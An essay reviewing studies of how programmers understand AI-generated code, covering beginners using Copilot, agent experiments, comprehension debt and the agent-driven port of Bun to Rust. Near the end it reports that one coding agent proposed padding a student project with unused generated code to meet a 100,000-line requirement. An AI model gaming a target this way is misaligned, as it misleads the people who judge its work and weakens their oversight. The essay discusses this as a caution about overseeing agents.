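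But Oertel and colleagues also see how a stronger model could help. Its code might be closer to what developers expect, it could give better explanations, and people would waste less time on errors that teach them nothing about the program. *TARS* (2026) describes an agent that explains code inside an editor and tailors the explanation to the reader. In a within-subjects study, the 18 participants understood code faster and had lower cognitive load when they used the agent.

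The agent in that study was there to explain code, though, while most people in the other experiments just wanted to finish a task. This difference may matter more than the strength of the model. People who want to understand a program will probably learn more from a better agent, because they will ask it questions and get better answers, but those who only want the program to work will have even less reason to look at the code. Most experiments so far have been closer to the second case, so I'd expect a larger loss of understanding if researchers repeated them with current agents and the same instructions, but nobody has shown this.

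Balepur and colleagues have released their materials, so a follow-up experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to build zic-zac-zoe with either the original agent or a current one, and tell half of each group in advance that they will have to explain the code. This would show how a stronger model affects understanding and how much of the loss in understanding disappears when people have a reason to read the code.

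## How programmers used the assistants and what they took in

In most of these experiments, nobody told the participants how to use their assistant. Some pasted in the task and accepted the result, while others asked narrow questions and read every change, so the averages can hide large differences between participants. In the first version of their paper, Qiao and Haque nevertheless generalize about developers, writing that they take an assistant's suggestions "without internalizing the underlying code structure". For earlier evidence they cite *The Widening Gap* (2024), in which Prather, Reeves and colleagues watched 21 beginners solve one short exercise.

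### Beginners who finished anyway

The beginners were taking their first programming course, at a small university in the United States, and had learned about loops two weeks earlier. They had 35 minutes to write a program that reads numbers until the user enters zero and then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. They could use Copilot's autocomplete and ChatGPT. They thought aloud while they worked, and an eye tracker recorded what they looked at.

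Twenty of the 21 students using AI assistants finished the exercise, ten of them in under 13 minutes. Of 31 earlier students who tried it without AI, 11 ran out of time. The two groups came from different courses, but the assistants probably helped.

Prather and colleagues still judged that ten of the 21 had struggled. Some made mistakes that beginners also make without AI, such as solving the wrong problem or sticking with an incorrect program because it looked nearly done. The tools caused other difficulties. Copilot's suggestions kept interrupting people who were trying to think, and sometimes misled them. One student, P21, was offered separate variables for a fixed number of inputs and concluded that the user would always enter four numbers. P21 built the whole program around that assumption and passed one of 25 tests.

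The other 11 mostly knew what they wanted to write and either used Copilot to write it faster or ignored it. P19 gave three variables sensible names, and Copilot then suggested the right loop. P19 read it, checked it against the task and finished in five minutes. P2 accepted only two of 20 suggestions and took seven minutes.

The researchers report that students who struggled accepted an average of 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for the other students. Their figures for individual students produce these averages only if P1, who had five kinds of difficulty and never finished, is counted among the students without difficulties. With P1 in the right group, the averages are 32.5% and 25.1%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Four of the ten who struggled accepted fewer than a quarter of the suggestions, so a high acceptance rate was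 an unreliable sign that a student was struggling.

### Misplaced confidence

All the earlier students who ran out of time knew that they hadn't solved the problem. With AI, nine of the ten who struggled ended up with a working program, so they could no longer tell from a failure that something was wrong. Prather and colleagues conclude that most of the ten thought they understood more than they did, and call this an "illusion of competence".

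One student, P7, claimed to use ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver" and asked it for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT provided the code as well. P7 copied it and later had to ask the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" Another student, P8, said ChatGPT had helped validate their own first attempt, although ChatGPT had supplied the solution.

The researchers didn't test how well anyone understood the finished program. They inferred overconfidence from what students said and did, but some of the remarks suggest self-doubt. While working, P8 said, "I feel kinda stupid for not thinking about that." Another struggling student, P17, said afterwards, "I really don't understand code at all," but still described ChatGPT as a kind of teacher. These two seem to have misjudged how they were using the assistant more than how much they understood.

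The agent users in the zic-zac-zoe experiment and the AI-steered developers in the ChatGPT experiment judged themselves more realistically. Beginners may be more prone to overconfidence because they know too little to notice what they're missing.

*The Widening Gap* gives little support to claims about developers in general. The students wrote a short program from scratch, so the study did not test whether they understood an existing code base. Those with lower course grades tended to have more difficulties, and about half of the class had none. Prather and colleagues also observed that participants could often recognize a correct solution but not produce one, which is a weakness in writing code more than in understanding it. The study is good evidence that some beginners can get a program working with AI while missing the basics. The comprehension scores in the Copilot experiment are more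 relevant to students who change a larger application.

### Going back to the code

In the Copilot recordings, the students spent 91% of their code-writing time entering or editing code by hand when they worked without Copilot and 28% when they had it, according to the first version of the paper. With Copilot, they spent most of the remaining time pasting code from the chat or having Copilot insert it. They still read the application's own code. The share of the session they spent looking at it fell only from 31% to 26%, which could easily be chance.

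In the latest version, Qiao, Haque and their co-authors split the students at the median comprehension score and compared how the two halves worked. Students in the upper half went from writing code to viewing code 4.7 times as often as those in the lower half. The upper half spent 8.2% of their time viewing Copilot's responses, compared with 24.0% for the lower half.

The researchers call the first habit a verification loop, in which programmers repeatedly switch between writing or inserting code and inspecting the result. This could help them understand the code. For example, a student who pastes in a function that saves a profile picture, then looks up where the application loads saved profiles, learns how the two are connected, whereas running the tests alone would show only whether the function passed.

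The figures for viewing responses are harder to interpret because the researchers put studying an explanation and finding the next block of code to copy in the same category. This makes it unclear whether reading the assistant's responses is unhelpful, as the figures seem to suggest.

Shihab and colleagues made a similar comparison in the first Copilot experiment, but they grouped students by tests passed because they hadn't measured understanding. The four higher performers spent 84% less of their code-writing time pasting code from the chat than the six lower performers. They also tended to accept more autocomplete suggestions, though that difference wasn't significant. One of the lower performers said that when code comes from somebody else's logic, "you don't know where it goes."

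The students were grouped by their total from both halves of the session, including the half without Copilot. The higher performers may therefore have been better programmers, regardless of how they used the assistant. Pasting also doesn't always go with poor results, since the AI-steered developers pasted ChatGPT's code and most of them finished the registration task.

### Prompts and reviews

Balepur and colleagues looked at how the 27 agent users in the zic-zac-zoe experiment wrote prompts and handled the agent's changes. Most prompts copied a requirement from the task description, such as adding a status element. A few translated the requirement into code, for example by naming the variable to display and the page element that should show it.

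The table gives students' average scores on the comprehension questions and on the quiz about web languages they took beforehand. Each student is counted in every row that applies to them.

| What the student did | Students | Comprehension | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| Copied the task criteria | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
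| Reported a problem to fix | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Translated the criteria into code terms | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| **Reviews** | | | |
| Sent the next prompt without reviewing (auto-accept) | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Edited or rejected changes | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all changes at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

The researchers write that students who copied the criteria had the lowest comprehension, but in their figures, students who asked for explanations scored slightly lower. In the Trio experiment, people who asked for explanations did better than those who delegated the coding. The different tests may explain why the results differ. An explanation of how Trio works helps with a quiz on Trio, but a general summary of a game doesn't help anyone recognize a line of its code. Or the six students may have asked for explanations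 because they were already confused.

Nearly all the students copied criteria, including at least seven of the nine who wrote technical prompts. Those nine did better than the other 18, who must have averaged about 63%, but the groups are so small that a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Balepur and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts comprehension from a student's background score and mix of prompts. It has the same problem of too few technical prompts, which made up only 9% of the total. For a student with a typical background score of 0.67 who wrote nothing but technical prompts, it predicts a comprehension score of

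0.714 + 0.569 × 0.67 = 1.095,

or about 110% correct. The model describes the mixtures of prompts that students actually wrote, and it can't say what would happen if somebody changed their style completely.

The comprehension gap between students who auto-accepted changes and those who reviewed them file by file is larger, at 16 percentage points, but the two groups also differed by 11 points on the background quiz. In the researchers' regression for review habits, each extra point on that quiz goes with about half a point of comprehension, so the difference in background would account for nearly 6 of the 16 points. The researchers describe all of these analyses as exploratory.

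Clicking "Accept" for each file doesn't prove that a student read it. Students who edited or rejected changes, seemingly the most active kind of review, scored no better than those who accepted everything with one click. They may have stepped in mainly when the agent had done poor work.

### Copied words and kept lines

Oertel and colleagues measured each participant's reliance on the chatbot by calculating what share of the words in the task description appeared in the participant's prompts, and what share of the lines in the final program had appeared in the chatbot's answers. They did not sort participants into types.

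Participants who copied more of the problem's wording or kept more generated lines unchanged later took longer to find each mutation in their generated code (p = 0.002 for copied words and just under 0.05 for kept lines). The slowdown was greatest for people who did both. People have to work out what a problem is to describe it in their own words, and what a line does to rewrite it, so those who do neither may never think the program through.

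Experience with chatbots didn't seem to help. Each extra point of self-rated experience, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 35% more time per mutation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the sample was small for a model with several interacting parts, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

The task participants were assigned may also have influenced how they worked. The chatbot could usually solve the line-break task from the description alone, but not the grade calculator, and for the invoice task people had to give it extra code. Participants with the line-break task could therefore copy the description and keep the answer, while the others had more reason to write their own prompts. The time people took to find mutations didn't differ significantly between the three tasks, which makes this less of a concern.

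### Good habits or good programmers?

These results are all associations, because the participants chose how to work. Skilled programmers may check generated code more often and also understand it better, even if checking doesn't improve their understanding.

Suppose that 80 people use an agent. Half are strong programmers who get 80% of the comprehension questions right, and half are weak ones who get 40% right. Reviewing the code has no effect on anybody's score, but strong programmers do it more often:

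| | Review the code | Don't review it | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong programmers | 30 | 10 | 80% |
| Weak programmers | 10 | 30 | 40% |

The 40 people who review their code average (30 × 80 + 10 × 40) / 40 = 70%. The 40 who don't average (10 × 80 + 30 × 40) / 40 = 50%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a gap of 20 percentage points and might recommend reviewing code, even though reviewing has no effect in this example.

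Balepur and colleagues took background into account, but this helps only as far as a short quiz can measure it. Motivation is another possible cause, because a student who finds the task interesting will probably read more of the code and try harder on the questions.

Understanding the code can also lead students to check it, because a student who knows how the application saves a profile knows which function to open after a change. A student who is lost has little idea where to look and may go back to the chat, which would explain why students with lower comprehension spent so much time viewing responses.

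The Copilot comparison is also limited because the researchers grouped students by their scores. The ratio of 4.7 is how much more often the high scorers went back to the code. A programmer deciding whether to adopt the habit needs to know how much higher the frequent checkers scored, and that difference could be modest. Splitting at the median also treats two students just either side of it as though they were as different as the best and the worst. With 15 students, each half has only seven or eight, so one who constantly switched back and forth could raise the ratio considerably. This was also the strongest association the researchers examined, and the strongest of several results in a small sample is usually partly due to chance.

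Qiao and Haque acknowledge in the latest version of their paper that ability could explain both the checking and the comprehension. They call for studies of whether encouraging people to verify code improves their understanding.

Alternatively, the way people prompt may affect the code they get. In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, agent users whose JavaScript was shorter and had fewer comments tended to understand it better. If students who copy in a long list of requirements get more code at once, their program may be harder to understand, even if they read it as carefully as others do.

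### Assigning a way of working

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding at random how each person will work. The zic-zac-zoe experiment did this with a chatbot that gave only snippets, which forced its users to write most of the code themselves. Chatbot users understood their code much better, but they took longer on the first task and got less of the game working, and one student called the chatbot "totally useless".

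Giving people the chance to review code seems to help less. The agent let students inspect and reject its edits, but even the seven who accepted changes file by file didn't reach the chatbot users' average.

Good examples in class may not be enough either. In the course that Prather and colleagues studied, the instructor had used Copilot and ChatGPT in front of the students from the first day and often discussed misleading or wrong answers. About half of the participating students still struggled. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether more would have struggled without these examples. The experiment by Franco and colleagues did have a comparison group, and written advice on learning with ChatGPT changed what students pasted in but not their exam results.

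Requirements that people can't skip look more promising. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, requiring novices to explain their plans before using AI seems to have prevented most of the loss in their ability to repair code. But they did no better than novices who had worked without AI, and the result might not apply to questions about their own programs.

Restricting an assistant does not always help students learn. Students in the Munich experiment knew no more after using a hints-only tutor than after using ordinary ChatGPT, although ordinary ChatGPT may not have reduced their learning in the first place.

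The easiest remedy may be to tell people that someone will question them about the code. A warning removed most of the memory loss in experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, but those didn't involve programming. The Trio participants did worse with AI even though they knew a quiz was coming, so a warning alone may not be enough.

Requiring programmers to explain or check the code also takes time, which could cancel out the benefit of using AI. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people reached passing code about ten minutes sooner with the chatbot. They could have spent three minutes explaining a method of that size and still kept most of the saving. A large change by an agent might take much longer to explain, and people would be tempted to ask the agent to explain it.

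The extra time also complicates any test of requiring programmers to explain their code. If they understand the code better, the reason may be the explaining or just the extra time spent looking at it. An experiment could separate the two by giving another group the same amount of time to read the code however they like.

### Remedies that still need testing

Qiao, Haque and their co-authors propose several ways to build checking into an assistant. Before writing anything, it could ask which files the programmer expects to change, and then point out where its solution differs. A "comprehension mode" could explain how a change affects other parts of the program. The assistant could also remind programmers to look at large changes they accepted without opening.

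Another suggestion is to have programmers predict the result of a test before they run it. With the `shipping` function, an assistant might ask what a non-member pays for delivery on an order of exactly 50. Someone who expects free delivery will be surprised by a charge of 5 and have a reason to look at the condition, which they would not have had if they had only seen that the tests passed.

The researchers also suggest showing a long solution in sections, so that people deal with one part before they see the next. They draw on *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques* (2025), by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, and on work by Pu and colleagues on assistants that offer help unprompted. They say such techniques "may preserve opportunities for reasoning", and call their proposals "design hypotheses rather than validated solutions".

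Balepur and colleagues want agents to discourage low-effort prompts, for example by asking users to review their code and rewrite a copied request in technical terms. This seems less promising because about 79% of the prompts in their experiment copied the criteria, so the agent would interrupt people constantly. Users who already know the right terms could comply most easily, while beginners might learn to write technical-sounding prompts, perhaps with another chatbot's help, without understanding the program any better.

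How an assistant displays code may affect what people learn as well as how much. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Chou and colleagues (2026) in which 16 people used an interface that displays an agent-built project as a graph. The interface shifted their understanding towards the relationships between components. That could help someone who has to maintain the whole system, but it doesn't necessarily mean the participants understood the project better overall.

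Some programmers have already developed their own habits for using assistants. In the interviews by Oertel and colleagues, seven of the 33 participants said they ask for less code at a time, and one described generating only "small nuggets". Six spend more time studying what they get, and six have the assistant explain code to them. Seven avoid generating code when they want to learn something or keep control of a hobby project. Eleven are more willing to delegate when the code is simple, easy to check or not critical. These are sensible ways to decide when understanding is worth the effort, but the interviews can't show whether programmers with these habits understand their code better.

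## What missing understanding costs later

Whether understanding generated code is worth the effort depends partly on what happens later to people who don't. Programmers often describe the consequences as a debt. In 1992, Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money, because the team delivers sooner but then works more slowly until somebody cleans up the code. Programmers now call this technical debt. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits Jason Gorman with extending the idea to understanding. Gorman warned in a 2025 blog post that teams build up "comprehension debt" when they produce code faster than they can understand it. Many others call it cognitive debt.

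Comprehension debt is the difference between what a person or team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. Someone who pasted in the `shipping` function unread has no debt if nobody ever has to work on it again. The debt appears when the shop wants to charge members for heavy parcels. It can disappear without anyone learning anything if an agent can reliably make the change.

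### Whose understanding is missing?

Oertel and colleagues define the debt as a person not understanding the software well enough to do a particular task. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, defines it as a team's gradual loss of a shared understanding of the software.

Suppose only one of a shop's five developers understands the checkout code. The other four have a debt in Oertel's sense whenever they need to change it. The team may have very little debt in Storey's sense, because no one has to understand everything as long as the others know whom to ask. If that developer leaves, the team has a serious problem, even though the other four understand as much as they did before.

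Storey also separates understanding from "intent debt", which builds up when nobody writes down what the software is for and why it works as it does. For example, a developer could understand every line of the `shipping` function and still not know whether the shop meant to charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50.

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in mental engagement rather than a gap in what somebody knows about a program. As Oertel and colleagues describe the study, it recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, though only 18 people took part in that last session. A developer could have excellent mental habits and still know nothing about the checkout code, so a study of essay writing can't show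 that software teams understand their code less.

Some authors define the debt as a cost instead of a gap. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes it as the learning, maintenance and accountability costs that people put off when AI produces code faster than they can explain, test and justify it. On this view, heavy use of AI may create little debt, while one critical component that nobody understands can create a lot.

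### Diaries and practitioners' accounts

Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. Teams of four to six students built an app over eight weeks. They could use AI however they liked, and the diaries didn't count towards their grades.

Ahmad found that debt built up in four ways. Some students put code into the project without understanding it. Some showed a chatbot only a fragment of the code and got an answer that didn't fit the rest of the project. Others came to rely on AI and spent less effort reading documentation or tracing errors themselves. Some didn't know enough to notice when the AI was wrong. Ahmad also found students who used AI to understand more, including one who made sure they understood generated code by rewriting it before using it.

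The clearest example of later trouble is a student whose code worked well at first, but who had "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax" when they wanted to change it. But students were struggling to explain their own programs before ChatGPT existed, and Ahmad had no comparison group without AI and didn't test anyone's understanding. The diaries contain only what students noticed and chose to write down. Answers that don't fit the project are partly a different problem, because the chatbot lacked information about the code. Even a student who understood the code might have had to spend time adapting the answer.

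Storey describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course that got stuck in week eight, when simple changes began breaking things in unexpected places. The team blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The example illustrates team-level debt well, but it covers only one team, whose code may also have been messy.

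Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied students who had deliberately handed most of the work to coding agents. Eighteen pairs had a week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines, and 33 of the 36 students answered a survey afterwards. On average, they credited themselves with half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code. Although they had a working application, most said they couldn't explain the code to a colleague or modify it without the agent. These are self-ratings, and the assignment was extreme, since two people can't carefully read 100,000 lines in a week, though only three pairs reached that size.

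*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest collection of accounts from professional work. It reviews 76 sources, 58 of them articles by practitioners and most of the rest by companies. In these sources, writers describe bugs that take longer to fix, developers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and new colleagues who can't find anyone to explain past decisions. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does".

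These accounts help identify what to look for, but they can't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who were already worried about it. Partly for this reason, they don't report how many sources mention each problem. The sources also aren't independent. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey, who also co-wrote the review, published an influential blog post on the subject. The researchers did exclude articles that merely repeated the post.

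Some practitioners suggest detecting the debt through figures that companies already collect, such as how long a team takes to recover from a failure. But recovery can also slow down because the system has grown or an experienced colleague is on holiday. Another suggestion is to test people's understanding more directly, by checking every three months whether two engineers can explain each of several files that change often and contain a lot of AI-written code.

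### Speed that faded and complexity that stayed

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened to 806 open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study compared changes in each project with changes in similar ones over the same months, so that a general trend in open-source software wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of Cursor.

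In the first month, developers added roughly three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. This gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% on average, code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high.

The complexity score adds up features that make code harder to follow, such as branches, loops and nesting, across the whole project. A project that doubles in size will therefore usually score much higher, even if the new code is as simple as the old. When the researchers controlled for size, Cursor raised complexity by only about 9% and had no significant effect on the number of warnings, so most of the increase came from having more code.

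Developers may have slowed down for reasons other than no longer understanding their projects. The researchers found that added complexity reduces later speed, but they estimate it would have to rise by about 300% to cancel out the gain from Cursor. They think many developers probably also got frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Projects still gained speed in months when somebody was editing Cursor's configuration files, which fits that explanation, although people may edit those files mainly when they're busy with the project.

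*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a follow-up on coding agents, found lasting gains in speed only in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. Those projects had 36% more commits (saved sets of changes) on average, compared with 3% more in projects that had already used an AI code editor. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second, but complexity in the second group was already unusually high two months before the agents arrived, so the agents may not have caused all of that increase.

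The increase also varies with how a team works. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects where agents came first. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without shared instructions for the AI and by 27% in those with them. The researchers warn that teams who write such instructions may simply be more disciplined.

All three studies measured code rather than developers' understanding of it. More complex code gives developers more to understand, so it can add to comprehension debt. But maintainers may know a complicated program very well, and a team can have a large debt on simple, well-tested code that nobody has read. Measuring that debt would require questioning the developers, which none of these researchers did.

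### How soon does the saving run out?

The experiment with planted errors makes it possible to put rough numbers on one small case. Oertel and colleagues found that participants needed an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce a working method with a chatbot and 24 minutes 41 seconds to write one by hand. The chatbot saved them 610 seconds, but they later spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors in the generated code than in their own. The saving would last for

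610 / 30 ≈ 20 searches.

This leaves out the errors they missed. Participants found 8.5 percentage points fewer of the four errors in generated code than in handwritten code, so they missed an extra 4 × 0.085 = 0.34 errors per search, or about one in every three searches. If a missed error later costs *m* seconds to deal with, the number of searches that use up the saving is

610 / (30 + 0.34 × *m*).

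| Later cost of one missed error | Average extra cost per search | Searches that use up the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 seconds | 20 |
| 1 minute | 50 seconds | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 3 min 54 s | 2.6 |
| 1 hour | 20 min 54 s | 0.5 |

Once a missed error takes more than about 28 minutes to deal with, a single search cancels, on average, the benefit of using the chatbot. In real software, an error that reaches customers can easily take longer than that. The result therefore depends much less on the 30 seconds than on what happens to unnoticed errors.

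The calculation is only an illustration, and for several reasons it may not apply to larger projects. Anyone who searched the same short method 20 times would get to know it, so the disadvantage would shrink with each search. It might also shrink over time, because participants did better on handwritten code mainly by remembering it, and they would eventually forget both versions. Few methods contain four errors at once. Participants also searched without AI, which could have found some of the errors for them.

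Other differences from the study would make missing understanding a bigger problem. Participants knew which method contained the errors and had its description in front of them. In a large system, a developer first has to work out which of thousands of functions is responsible, and the fault may lie in how two of them interact. The developer may also have to understand code that several colleagues generated, not just their own.

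The time saved can also be much larger. If an agent saves a week of work, its users can spend many extra hours debugging and still save time overall. The agent may also produce better code than they would have written, as it seems to have done for zic-zac-zoe.

### Do people still need to understand code that agents can repair?

If an agent can also find and fix the errors, people may need to understand much less. Most of the experiments can't settle this, because they tested people later without an assistant that could write or repair the code for them. They show how much understanding helps someone working largely alone. To measure how much it helps someone with an agent, researchers would have to give everyone the same program and a current agent, have a randomly chosen half study the code first, and then ask both halves to repair and extend it.

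The best evidence that people can manage with less understanding of their code comes from very large projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do this, but agents running Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, adding more than a million lines. To read them all in that time, Sumner would have had to read about 63 lines a minute, day and night.

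Instead, Sumner had one instance of Claude write the new code for each file and two others look for mistakes in it. One reviewer caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same piece of memory twice. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reports that Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version of Bun since June 2026 and that "barely anyone noticed". Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, so it has an interest in the story, but a serious failure in such a widely used program would have been hard to hide.

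The port shows that people can successfully replace a huge program without reading every line. But it was an unusually favourable case, because the old program already defined the correct behaviour and Bun had a test suite with a million checks that worked regardless of which language Bun was written in. A team building a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and usually has fewer tests.

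Sumner had also written Bun's first version by hand and understood it very well. Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and then read the resulting guide. The new code kept the old structure so that the team could still maintain it. The port is therefore good evidence that an expert can direct agents without checking each line, but it gives little reason to think that a team with no understanding of Bun could have done the same.

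One student in the zic-zac-zoe experiment asked why anyone should learn to make something that AI can make for them. That's a reasonable question about a small game that nobody will maintain, and Balepur and colleagues accept that finishing quickly may be enough for personal projects. But the student's question has little bearing on a payroll system that a company will use for ten years.

Storey mentions the stronger argument that managers have always had to trust people whose work they don't understand in detail. Programmers also depend on libraries they have never read. But somebody else usually understands that work and can answer questions about it, and with generated code there may be no such person. A new agent can read the code and reconstruct how it works, but it can't recover the reason for a choice if nobody recorded it.

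### Faults, responsibility and control

The simplest argument for understanding code is that tests miss faults, such as a wrong delivery charge on an order of exactly 50. An agent could point out this case, just as Claude found errors in the Bun port that the compiler had missed, but someone still has to decide what the charge should be. The shop's owner could do that without reading any code, so this argument supports knowing what the software should do more strongly than knowing every line.

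Accountability is harder to test. Oertel and colleagues describe a focus group of 22 people, run by van Heesch and colleagues, that saw cognitive debt as the risk of accepting responsibility for parts of a system one doesn't fully understand. Tavantzis and colleagues found similar concerns among practitioners. These are opinions about what people should be responsible for, not measurements of harm. A company can refund an overcharged customer without anyone understanding the fault, but it needs a correct explanation of the fault to say who else paid too much. An agent may provide one, but a person who doesn't know the code will find it hard to tell whether it is right.

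That difficulty is common among people learning to use agents. In the survey by Pinto and colleagues, 61% of the students thought they could write instructions that get an agent to do what they want, but only 36% thought they could judge whether its code was correct.

Balepur and colleagues also argue that people need to be able to work when AI is unavailable, for example during an outage or on confidential projects. The evidence on this is mixed. None of the AI-steered developers in the larger ChatGPT experiment completed a task without ChatGPT, but they may already have been weaker programmers. In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, the agent users coped about as well as the others when they lost their agent. Many teams could wait out a short outage, and confidentiality doesn't always rule out AI. Oertel and colleagues, for example, ran a model on their own computers to protect participants' data.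 The argument is strongest for systems that somebody has to repair immediately, such as a hospital's.

Overseeing the agents is a more serious problem, because an agent can meet a target in a way its user didn't want. In the course that Pinto and colleagues studied, all three pairs who reached 100,000 lines did so with generated code that their application never used. One pair's agent had proposed this. Someone who looked only at the line count and the working application would have thought the pair had met the requirement.

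The researchers found the padding without reading all of the class's 780,614 lines. They noticed files that repeated the same few lines thousands of times, wrote programs to search every project for duplicated and unused code, and then inspected the suspicious cases by hand. People can therefore oversee far more code than they can read, provided they know what to search for and understand enough to judge what they find. Reading every line is already impossible in the largest projects, but a person who can't follow the suspicious lines has to rely on the agent's explanation of them.
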